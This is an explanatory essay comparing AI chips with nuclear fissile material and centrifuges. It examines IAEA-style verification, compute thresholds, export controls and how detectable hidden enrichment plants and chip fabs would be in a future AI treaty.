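# AI chips compared with fissile material, and what inspectors of AI development could not detect

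## Nuclear inspection and AI training: the background

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep to it. One of the oldest verification systems is nuclear safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, uses to check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The safeguards consist of accounting, seals, measurements and inspections. People who want international limits on artificial intelligence often take this system as their template. Training an advanced AI model requires thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, and several proposals treat these chips like enriched uranium, as a scarce physical input that inspectors could count and trace. Judging the comparison requires some knowledge of how a country gets from uranium ore to a bomb, and how a company gets from a chip design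 to a working model.

### From ore to weapon

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain the weapon's chain reaction. Natural uranium is unsuitable because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope (a form of the element with a particular atomic weight) that sustains the reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Plants near the mine concentrate the ore into an oxide powder called yellowcake. Conversion plants turn the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed, and enrichment plants then raise the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning the gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. The main threshold in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) is 20 per cent. Uranium at or above that level is highly enriched, and the agency treats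 it as usable in a weapon without further enrichment, although weapon designers prefer a level closer to 90 per cent.

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but a reactor makes it when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays in two steps into plutonium-239. The plutonium stays in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically.

Making the material for a nuclear bomb is harder than designing the bomb. The uranium weapon that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 used a design that nobody had tested at full scale. The IAEA's planning figures reflect this difference. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. The estimate is one to three weeks for pure oxides, one to three months for spent fuel, and three months to a year for low-enriched or natural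 uranium. These times assume that the state has already built and tested every other part of the weapon. That assumption is deliberately pessimistic and doesn't prove that the remaining engineering is trivial. But inspectors can't rule out that a state already has a finished design, so the IAEA has organised its work around guarding the material.

The agency measures nuclear material in significant quantities. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, which comes to about 28 kilograms of metal at 90 per cent enrichment or 125 kilograms at 20 per cent. For uranium that would still need enriching, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. These amounts include an allowance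 for losses in manufacture, so they are larger than what would end up in the bomb.

### What inspectors do

Under nuclear safeguards, a state first declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors then check the declaration in four ways.

Nuclear inspectors begin by auditing a site's accounts. Operators divide their sites into accounting zones, record every receipt, shipment and loss in each zone, and periodically take stock of everything on hand. According to Krawec (2026), *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, each stock-take must give the material's type, quantity, exact location and physical form, and any change since the previous report. Inspectors compare these lists with the plant's operating logs and the state's own reports, and the IAEA matches each shipment recorded at one site against a receipt at another. Reactor fuel comes in separate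 assemblies, which are easy to count. Powders, gases and solutions must be weighed and analysed, and the measurements never exactly match the accounts. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". None of this accounting depends on radioactivity, so the same methods could be used for other goods, such as gold or whisky.

Accounting records are also easy to falsify. The IAEA's catalogue of concealment methods includes overstating how much material left the plant, borrowing material from another site during an inspection, and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Seals and cameras make some of these tricks harder. A seal joins the moving parts of a container so that nobody can open it without leaving evidence. Simple seals are single-use and carry a unique number and surface markings. Electronic seals monitor a loop of fibre-optic cable and log every opening. Together with cameras,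 seals let inspectors who measured a container in March treat it as unchanged in September, which the agency calls continuity of knowledge. A broken seal doesn't show that anything is missing, but it does mean that inspectors have to measure again. Seals and cameras work on any object, radioactive or not, although the IAEA supplements them at some doorways and reactor cores with radiation detectors, which trigger an alarm or a count when a fuel element passes.

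Inspectors use radiation to identify and measure nuclear material. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector held against a drum can identify the uranium inside and estimate its enrichment. Plutonium also fissions spontaneously and releases neutrons in near-simultaneous bursts, and the rate of those bursts gives the amount of plutonium present. Uranium fissions spontaneously far too rarely for this method, so inspectors expose it to a neutron source and count the fissions that follow. They can also confirm spent fuel from above a storage pool by the blue glow it produces in the water. All these emissions are signatures, physical traces that reveal something to an observer, and the owner of the material cannot switch them off. However, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) puts their range at a few metres for plutonium and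 highly enriched uranium, so inspectors can use a detector to identify what is in a drum but not to find a drum in an unknown warehouse.

Inspectors seldom measure everything. For a store of N similar items, the IAEA's basic formula for the number to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the chance of missing a diversion that the agency is prepared to accept, and D is the number of items a state would have to empty to collect one significant quantity. Take a store of 200 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A state would need to empty four of them, and for a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one empty can the inspectors must check 88. If each can held only 100 grams, the state would have to empty 80, and six checks would be enough. So sampling is cheap when a cheat has to tamper with many items and expensive when a few will do.

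The last kind of work is swiping surfaces for particles. A two-person team wipes equipment, walls or ledges with ultra-clean cotton cloth and sends the cloth to a laboratory. Handling uranium or plutonium sheds specks a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and a single speck can reveal what a plant has been processing. The analysis relies only partly on radioactivity. The laboratory screens incoming swipes by their gamma rays and by X-ray fluorescence, but the detailed work is largely mass spectrometry, which sorts atoms by weight and would also work on stable elements. Swiping requires matter that sticks to surfaces and whose mix of isotopes shows how it was made.

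### From chip design to a working model

The AI supply chain begins with a chip design, usually from a company such as Nvidia that owns no chip factory. An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires. The common types are graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A chip factory, or fab, prints the design onto silicon wafers. For the most advanced chips, the fab usually belongs to TSMC in Taiwan. Other plants package the chips with fast memory, and server makers mount them on boards. An operator then installs thousands of them in a data centre, a building with the electricity, cooling and internal network to run them together.

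An AI model is a file of numbers called weights, from a few billion to trillions of them, and a training run is the computation that sets their values. In the simplest case, the developer starts with random weights and runs a batch of text through the model, which predicts each next word or word fragment (a "token"). The developer then measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and repeats the process for trillions of tokens. Inference is running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce outputs for users. Training and inference run on the same chips.

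Engineers measure the computation used to train or run a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, passing one token through a model takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. In training, calculating the adjustments to the weights takes about four more per weight. Training therefore requires roughly 6 × weights × tokens operations, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Inference skips the adjustments and takes about two operations per weight for each token.

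A FLOP total is a number of operations, and is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, can perform up to about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Analysts use the H100 as a unit of comparison, so a chip with twice that rate counts as two H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because chips differ in the number formats they handle best, and memory and network speed also limit a training run. A large run might achieve 40 per cent of the peak rate. At that rate, a single H100 would need nearly eighty years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

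Lawmakers have already written FLOP thresholds into statute, and treaty drafters have proposed lower ones. The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit which holds that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out two thresholds, which a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce.

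| Training compute | Source of the threshold | Effect of crossing it | Time on 10,000 H100s at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft treaty (proposed) | The run needs approval and monitoring | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft treaty (proposed) | Prohibition | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act (law) | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk"; its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | 29 days |
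| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 (law) | The developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents | 9½ months |

The two laws impose extra duties at their thresholds but ban nothing, and they rely mainly on developers to report when a model crosses them. The treaty draft would ban training runs a hundred times smaller than those that trigger the Californian law. Scher and colleagues defend the low threshold by arguing that nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear. They accept that it would cover models already in circulation in 2025, citing estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The draft would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025.

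### Two questions for an inspectorate

An inspector who visits a declared enrichment plant checks whether the country's declaration about it is true. Even a perfect result there does not show whether the country has a second plant that it never declared. Nuclear specialists call the first question the correctness of a declaration and the second its completeness. Undeclared activity is activity that a party did not report although an agreement required it to.

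Until 1991, according to Mayhew and colleagues, IAEA safeguards in practice concentrated on declared material at declared sites. The discovery that year of a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme showed how much these safeguards missed. The agency's board responded in 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol. States that accept it report on far more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors into places beyond the declared facilities.

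The agency now issues different conclusions for the two questions. For 2024, the IAEA concluded for 75 states that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which covers completeness as well as correctness. For 61 others with the same agreements in force, it reached that conclusion only for the material they had declared. For 2025, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) lists 75 states with the wider conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. Even the wider conclusion means only that the agency found no indication of hidden activity after reviewing everything available to it, which is much weaker than proof that there is none.

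Iran has given inspectors hard cases of both undeclared activity and declarations they could not verify without access. In 2019 and 2020 IAEA inspectors visited three places that Iran had not declared, at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and swipe samples from each contained man-made uranium particles, which exposed the undeclared activity. More recently, the European Union noted in June 2026 that the agency could not verify Iran's previously declared highly enriched uranium because Iran had not cooperated. Reuters (2026), in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, described an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but still had not let anyone inspect. According to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026), the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held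 nuclear material.

Both questions carry over to AI. Suppose a company declares a data centre with 20,000 chips and reports that they run only inference. An inspector can count the chips and try to determine what they are computing. Finding another 20,000 chips in an undeclared building is a different job, because inspectors have no address to visit. The draft by Scher and colleagues divides the work similarly. Inspectors with continuing physical access would watch the chips at monitored sites, while intelligence and police agencies would search for the rest through supply-chain records, electricity consumption, challenge inspections and whistleblowers.

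## How far chips correspond to uranium

The idea of tracking chips the way inspectors track uranium is older than the MIRI draft. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described it in an appendix. The nineteen co-authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argued that governments could govern AI through computing power, or compute, because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hardware is not. They found the comparison with uranium encouraging but imperfect, and in a footnote they changed it in a way that affects what an inspector would count.

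### Yellowcake or centrifuge

In the appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare two chains of production. Mining yields yellowcake, and enrichment turns it into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Fabrication yields chips, and training uses them to produce a model that falls below or above some level of capability. All of these steps are slow, difficult and expensive, so an outsider might be able to monitor them. Both chains end in something with safe and harmful uses, and both involve a numerical grade, which is the level of enrichment for uranium and operations per watt for chips. Chips correspond to yellowcake in this comparison because each is the input to the decisive step, training for chips and enrichment for yellowcake.

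The footnote treats chips as more like centrifuges than uranium, because training uses chips to process data, much as enrichment uses centrifuges to process uranium. A data centre is then more like an enrichment plant. The table shows both comparisons. The footnote covers only data, chips and data centres, and the other entries in the table's last column follow from those.

| Nuclear chain | Counterpart if a chip is yellowcake | Counterpart if a chip is a centrifuge |
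|---|---|---|
| Mine | Chip factory | Collection of data |
| Uranium fed into the plant | Chips | Data |
| Centrifuge factory | None | Chip factory |
| Centrifuge | None | Chip |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre | Data centre |
| Enriched uranium | Trained model | Trained model |

Nuclear material accounting tracks uranium. If a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, then data and model weights correspond to uranium. Anyone with access to these files can copy them, so inspectors would have to count the chips instead.

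Counting centrifuges is a closer precedent for a chip registry than accounting for nuclear fuel, but a less encouraging one. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at its main enrichment plant for ten years. It also agreed to store surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring and let the agency watch the manufacture of rotor tubes and bellows, which are critical parts. Iran stopped the extra monitoring in February 2021. The agency could still measure the uranium at declared plants, but it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making, and it has said that it cannot reconstruct the missing record.

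### What changes when the controlled item is a machine

Twenty-eight kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, one significant quantity, can go into one bomb. A second bomb needs a second batch, so the amount of material a state has limits the number of weapons it can make. Chips can be reused after each training run, so the number of chips limits only how fast their owner can train models. At 40 per cent of their peak rate, 10,000 H100s could complete about 126 training runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year, and could do the same the year after.

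Centrifuges have the same property, and nuclear analysts have a measure for it. They count enrichment in separative work units, which express how much sorting of light atoms from heavy ones a job requires. Getting from natural uranium to 28 kilograms at 90 per cent takes about 5,400 units, if the waste still holds 0.3 per cent uranium-235. So

years needed = 5,400 ÷ (number of centrifuges × units per centrifuge per year)

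With 5,400 centrifuges that each manage one unit a year, roughly the performance of early designs, the answer is one year. The shortest time in which a state could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb is its breakout time, and Sastry and colleagues give it as the reason why non-proliferation efforts concentrate on enrichment capacity. The arithmetic for AI has the same form:

seconds needed = FLOP in the training run ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

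The MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Running at 40 per cent of peak, these chips would reach the draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and its ban at 10^24 FLOP in about five years. So a cap on the number of chips does little unless it is low enough to make a banned training run impractically slow, or somebody also checks what the chips are doing.

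The two formulas differ in their numerators. Physics fixes the separative work for a given feed, product and waste, so it is the same now as in 1945. The number of FLOP needed to train a dangerous model has no such fixed value, and it keeps falling as algorithms improve.

Chips also lose their usefulness much faster than uranium. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so highly enriched uranium from the 1950s is as usable as a fresh batch. Chips fail, and newer designs do more computation with the same electricity. If chip factories stopped production, the world's stock of useful chips would shrink, which would give inspectors an advantage that nuclear inspectors have never had.

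But that could take a long time. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that developers had trained most of that year's models on Hopper, the chip generation that includes the 2022 H100. He argued that a country with spare electricity can make up for old chips by installing more of them. Similarly, Iran's first enrichment plants ran thousands of centrifuges based on a 1970s design.

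AI chips can switch from inference to training, much as a centrifuge plant can switch from reactor fuel to bomb material. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from around 2021 that inference made up 80 to 90 per cent of AI computing, according to Nvidia, and 90 per cent at Amazon's cloud business. If those shares still held, an operator that moved every chip from inference to training would have several times its previous training capacity, provided that fast enough network links connected the chips. A centrifuge plant makes the switch by rearranging its piping or feeding the product through again. This leaves particles with a new mix of isotopes, which inspectors can collect with a cotton cloth, whereas wiping a chip would not reveal what it had last been used for.

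### The four properties

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people. Compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it comes from a concentrated supply chain. They rate it "high" on all four relative to the other inputs to AI, but it can look rather different when compared with uranium.

Sastry and colleagues argue that AI computing is detectable because of its size. A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking, and occupies an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. Uranium gives off radiation in any quantity, but a centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year needs only a small fraction of that power. An outsider therefore has a better chance of noticing a big data centre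 than a small enrichment plant. A single chip in a suitcase, however, is far harder to detect than a lump of plutonium because, as Sastry and colleagues note, chips emit nothing that detectors at ports can register.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever has one can keep other people from using it, by unplugging it or cutting its network connection. A chip that is busy with one user's calculation also cannot do another's. Published algorithms have neither property. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.

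Chips resemble uranium in this property, with the large exception that people can use them from another country. A company that rents chips in a foreign data centre receives only data, whereas a country that buys enrichment from a foreign plant still has to take delivery of the uranium. US export law long depended on where the chips were sent, and the Commerce Department moved to close this gap in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a rule restricting chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of compute remotely to companies based in Macau or in the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

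Chips do best on quantifiability because they come in whole units with known speeds, memory sizes and connection rates. A plant that handles uranium powder or gas always has some material unaccounted for, whereas the chips in a hall can be counted exactly. However, a significant quantity of uranium corresponds to about one weapon, while a count of 20,000 chips can't be matched to a particular danger without knowing how long they ran and on what.

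Sastry and colleagues think compute may have an advantage over nuclear technology because its supply is more concentrated. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, controls trade in dual-use goods, such as special steels and machine tools, that have both nuclear and ordinary uses. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in chip production have only one. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design was also above 90 per cent.

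Having a single supplier makes EUV machines easier to control, because a government has to persuade only that company's home country, whereas a nuclear exporter may need the agreement of dozens of countries. But the number of current suppliers doesn't measure how many others could make the product. Four companies dominate commercial uranium enrichment, yet Pakistan, North Korea and Iran built their own enrichment plants. China already makes AI chips without EUV machines, using a 7-nanometre process that is several generations old. Patel and Huang disagreed about how far this substitution had gone. Patel cited estimates that it left China with about a tenth of American computing capacity. Huang replied that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had shipped "millions" and that its customers could link older chips together to make up the difference.

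### Objections to the comparison

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that the nuclear control system is in effect an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere, and the essay argues that AI has no such input. Compute comes closest, but smugglers have carried advanced Nvidia chips into China despite tight controls. The lead held by a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary, and somewhat less advanced know-how is already spreading. Better algorithms may also reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

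These facts show that chips are imperfectly excludable, a weaker conclusion than the essay's. The essay contrasts chips with "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials", but uranium ore is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin. The scarce materials are enriched uranium and separated plutonium, both of which are manufactured. States keep them scarce by restricting the equipment used to make them and monitoring the plants, and a chip regime would have to work the same way. Nuclear controls have also been evaded. Sastry and colleagues point out that North Korea built its arsenal partly through illegal networks, but they still credit the system with some of the low rate of proliferation and the absence of any nuclear terrorism in nearly eighty years. They add that the system grew over decades in response to crises, so a version for AI would not come ready-made.

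The objection that chips are general-purpose is harder to answer. Uranium in bulk has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity has countless uses, but inspectors can track the fuel to the power station and ignore how customers use the power. With AI chips, people do many kinds of work on the controlled item itself. One data centre may be serving a hospital, a bank, a film studio and a weapons laboratory, and an inspector who wants to separate permitted work from forbidden work has to learn something about all of it. Controls on chips can therefore intrude on privacy, and concentrate power in whoever runs the controls, more than controls on uranium do.

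Sastry and colleagues concede that an observer can infer a narrower set of uses from enriched uranium than from a capable model, and that monitoring computations is probably too intrusive for international use with the methods of 2024. They propose governing only data-centre chips in industrial quantities and leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone. This would exempt phones, cars and office computers, and so most of the world's computer users, but an inspector would still need to distinguish between the kinds of work that customers run in large data centres. The American rule on remote access has the same problem. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, on the ground that they pose a smaller threat, so somebody has to establish which customers are running such systems. The rule relies on data centres and exporters to find this out by investigating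 their customers.

The AI Frontiers essay's remaining objection is that AI and nuclear weapons differ in how they provide strategic value. A state either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even one crude weapon changes how others treat it. AI is more like engines or electricity, where the benefit rises with performance. The essay allows that superintelligence might one day give its first owner a decisive advantage, but regards the concept as ambiguous and unproven.

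An AI treaty would have no equivalent of the significant quantity, the unit nuclear inspectors use, which is an estimate of how much material is needed for one bomb. The compute thresholds in existing laws and in the MIRI draft run from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. If each additional chip gives a rival a little more capability, though, that may be an argument for export controls, because withholding some chips would help even when others get through.

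### Bombs and uranium in the export disputes

AI executives were making nuclear comparisons well before the chip disputes of 2026. According to the AI Frontiers essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited the IAEA as a model for AI in a 2025 interview, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for an agency on the same scale. Those remarks were about institutions, but the comparison shifted to the chips themselves and became much more aggressive when the United States moved in January 2026 to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more capable successor to the H100.

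Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that month, he called chips and chip-making tools the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI. He compared selling them to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. He had already made the comparison to North Korea at Davos, in an interview quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

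In the April interview, Patel put a milder version of the analogy to Huang, comparing compute to enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses but which the United States still would not ship to a rival. Huang called it "a lousy analogy" and said that China can make chips for itself. The next month, Tom's Hardware reported a sharper reply, in which Huang called the analogy "stupid" because a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and he recommends them to his family, but he recommends atomic bombs to nobody.

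Huang's answer works against the bomb comparison. It is weaker against the centrifuge comparison, because governments restrict the sale of centrifuges even though they aren't weapons either. Most of the billion GPUs are graphics cards in personal computers, whereas the dispute was about data-centre chips. His point about Chinese manufacture is stronger, since it applies to any version of the analogy. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in the dispute, and so does Amodei, on the other side.

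The argument was still going at the end of the year. In September, Gibbons (2026) warned in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. When Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Senator Bernie Moreno told him that Nvidia's chips can be weaponised to kill Americans (Gioino, 2026, *‘You don’t make Uncrustables’*). Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

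Huang and Patel disagreed about whether dangerous AI models require some threshold amount of compute. Huang argued that a chip ban could prevent dangerous Chinese models only if China had almost no compute, and that China had long since passed whatever amount such models require. Patel denied that any such threshold existed, arguing that more compute trains a better model and runs more copies of it, and that a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. He added that Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software, ahead of its Chinese competitors, and could hold it back for a month while American companies repaired their systems. On this view, a chip ban that China partly evades is still worth having if it preserves such a lead.

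Many of the people who disagree about the analogy accept some form of this reply. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may do more to delay the spread of a capability than to prevent it, and that society should use the delay to prepare. The AI Frontiers essay opposes the nuclear framework but grants that export controls provide some time. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead without sustained domestic investment.

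Delaying a rival is a reasonable aim for an export control, but a treaty that forbids certain training runs can tolerate much less leakage. If a government tries to keep a million H100-equivalents from a rival and 1 per cent get through, it has still withheld 99 per cent of the compute, which its officials could fairly call a success. But the 10,000 chips that got through could complete a training run at the MIRI draft's prohibited level every three days.

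## Hiding a leading-edge chip factory and hiding an enrichment plant

A government that can't buy or smuggle enough chips could try to make them in secret, as several governments have tried to do with enriched uranium. A factory for advanced chips would be harder to hide than a centrifuge plant because, at least for now, it can't be small, independent of foreign suppliers or hard for outsiders to notice, as a centrifuge plant can.

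### The work behind one bomb

The figure of about 5,400 separative work units for one bomb comes from a formula:

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the kilograms of enriched product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The physicist Paul Dirac derived the function V. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction, so removing uranium-235 from the waste also counts as work.

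At 90 per cent enrichment, one significant quantity is 27.78 kilograms of uranium. Suppose the plant starts with natural uranium, at 0.711 per cent, and leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste. As much uranium-235 must come out as went in, so the feed is 27.78 × (0.9 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 6,062 kilograms, of which 6,035 end up as waste. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass gives

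49 + 34,828 − 29,517 = 5,360 units,

or roughly 5,400. Leaving only 0.25 per cent in the waste would save ore but raise the work to about 5,800 units.

The number of centrifuges needed to make one significant quantity a year depends on the model. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) lists the yearly output of five models. Dividing 5,360 by each output gives the number needed.

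| Centrifuge | Separative work units per year | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 (Pakistan's first, aluminium) | 1–3 | 1,800–5,400 |
| P-2 (Pakistan's second, steel) | 5 | 1,070 |
| Russian | 10 | 540 |
| Urenco TC-12 (European) | 40 | 130 |
| American | 300 | 18 |

A new proliferator would more plausibly have a centrifuge like the P-2 than the 12-metre American machine. Habib estimates that 1,000 P-2 centrifuges draw about 200 kilowatts and occupy about 500 square metres, so 1,070 would draw about 215 kilowatts and occupy the area of about two tennis courts. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp, who describes a one-bomb-a-year plant as small enough to fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, at a cost of perhaps $20 million in 2014. By contrast, the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered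 44 acres under one roof, employed some 12,000 people at its peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

### Warm roofs and cool ones

The Oak Ridge plant used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors force uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, Physics Today, 2008) explains why such plants were so big. One diffusion stage raises the ratio of light to heavy isotopes by at most 0.4 per cent, so a plant needs thousands of stages to reach weapon grade, and every stage has compressors that give off heat. One centrifuge raises the ratio by 20 to 50 per cent, so a centrifuge plant can reach weapon grade in 30 to 40 stages.

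Satellites can detect the heat from a diffusion plant. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, studied the plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, which typically drew 1,000 megawatts. A thermal image taken by the Landsat-5 satellite in March 1994 clearly shows the warm roofs of the plant's three main buildings, although each pixel covers a square of ground 120 metres across. In an image from a windy day in February 1991, the roofs are fainter, but warm plumes from the cooling towers stand out.

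A satellite like this can miss even a diffusion plant. A 1989 Landsat-5 image of China's plant at Lanzhou showed no warm roof. The plant was 600 metres long but only 60 metres wide, half the width of a pixel, and Zhang and von Hippel could not tell whether it was idle or the image was too coarse to show its heat.

Centrifuge plants are much harder to see than gaseous diffusion plants because they use roughly a tenth as much electricity for the same work. Zhang and von Hippel estimate that they give off 150 to 460 watts of heat per square metre of floor, compared with 2,600 at the Portsmouth diffusion plant and about 70 in an American office building. They also estimate that Pakistan's centrifuges at Kahuta would fit into 650 to 1,100 square metres, at most a tenth of a Landsat-5 pixel. They thought a sharper thermal camera, with 20-metre pixels, might detect the heat, but one warm pixel is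 poor evidence of a bomb programme.

Other signatures are just as weak. The pipes in a centrifuge plant run mostly below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and very little uranium leaks out. According to Wood, Glaser and Kemp, the uranium that does escape is undetectable beyond a few kilometres. Inspectors would probably have to know a plant's location already to get close enough to detect the magnetic field of its centrifuge motors, which weakens with the cube of distance. Habib calculated that 1,000 P-2 machines could be detected from one to two kilometres away with bare motors, about 100 metres with a centimetre of aluminium around each motor, and under 10 metres with five centimetres.

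An opposition group revealed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002. By then the centrifuge programme had been running in secret for more than fifteen years.

Since inspectors may never find a small enrichment plant, Wood, Glaser and Kemp suggest monitoring the material that goes into it. The plant in the worked example needs six tonnes of natural uranium in the form of hexafluoride, and safeguards inspectors had traditionally paid little attention to the plants that make hexafluoride. With closer accounting there, a state that wanted to cheat would also have to build a secret conversion plant. They also recommend keeping stocks of low-enriched uranium away from enrichment plants and in a different chemical form, because a state that starts with low-enriched uranium can get to a bomb about three times faster.

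### Who can build a centrifuge

Control of inputs matters more if almost any state can make centrifuges, as Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. Kemp holds that nearly all states could now build the basic machine, which dates from the 1960s, without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. The article draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on declassified studies by the American and British governments. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in a commentary on the article, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, that thirteen of the twenty countries had no outside help.

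The remaining obstacle is organisational. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq had failed because they did not. Jenkins adds that Kemp does not want to abolish export controls, which can slow a programme and keep it from building high-performance machines.

If Kemp is right, most countries without nuclear weapons lack them because they decided against them, and scarce equipment explains less than supporters of supply controls tend to assume. This weakens the nuclear precedent for controlling chips, because the success of non-proliferation doesn't show that governments can keep a technology scarce for decades. On Kemp's account, they didn't do so with centrifuges. A chip treaty would have to keep chipmaking technology scarce, and the case that it could rests on how hard it is to build an advanced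 fab.

### What a fab needs

A fab builds chips in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch away or deposit material to match. An advanced processor takes many hundreds of steps over about three months. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths of light. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light at 193 nanometres, and the best of them, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light at 13.5 nanometres.

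The EUV machine is the hardest part of a secret fab to obtain. ASML, the only maker, has sold a few hundred, at well over $100 million each, and knows where they went. The Dutch government has never licensed one for China. Each machine weighs more than 100 tonnes, travels in dozens of freight containers and draws about a megawatt, several times as much as the whole P-2 plant. An observer could trace a machine through sales records, export licences and shipping, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) therefore identifies ASML as a place to watch.

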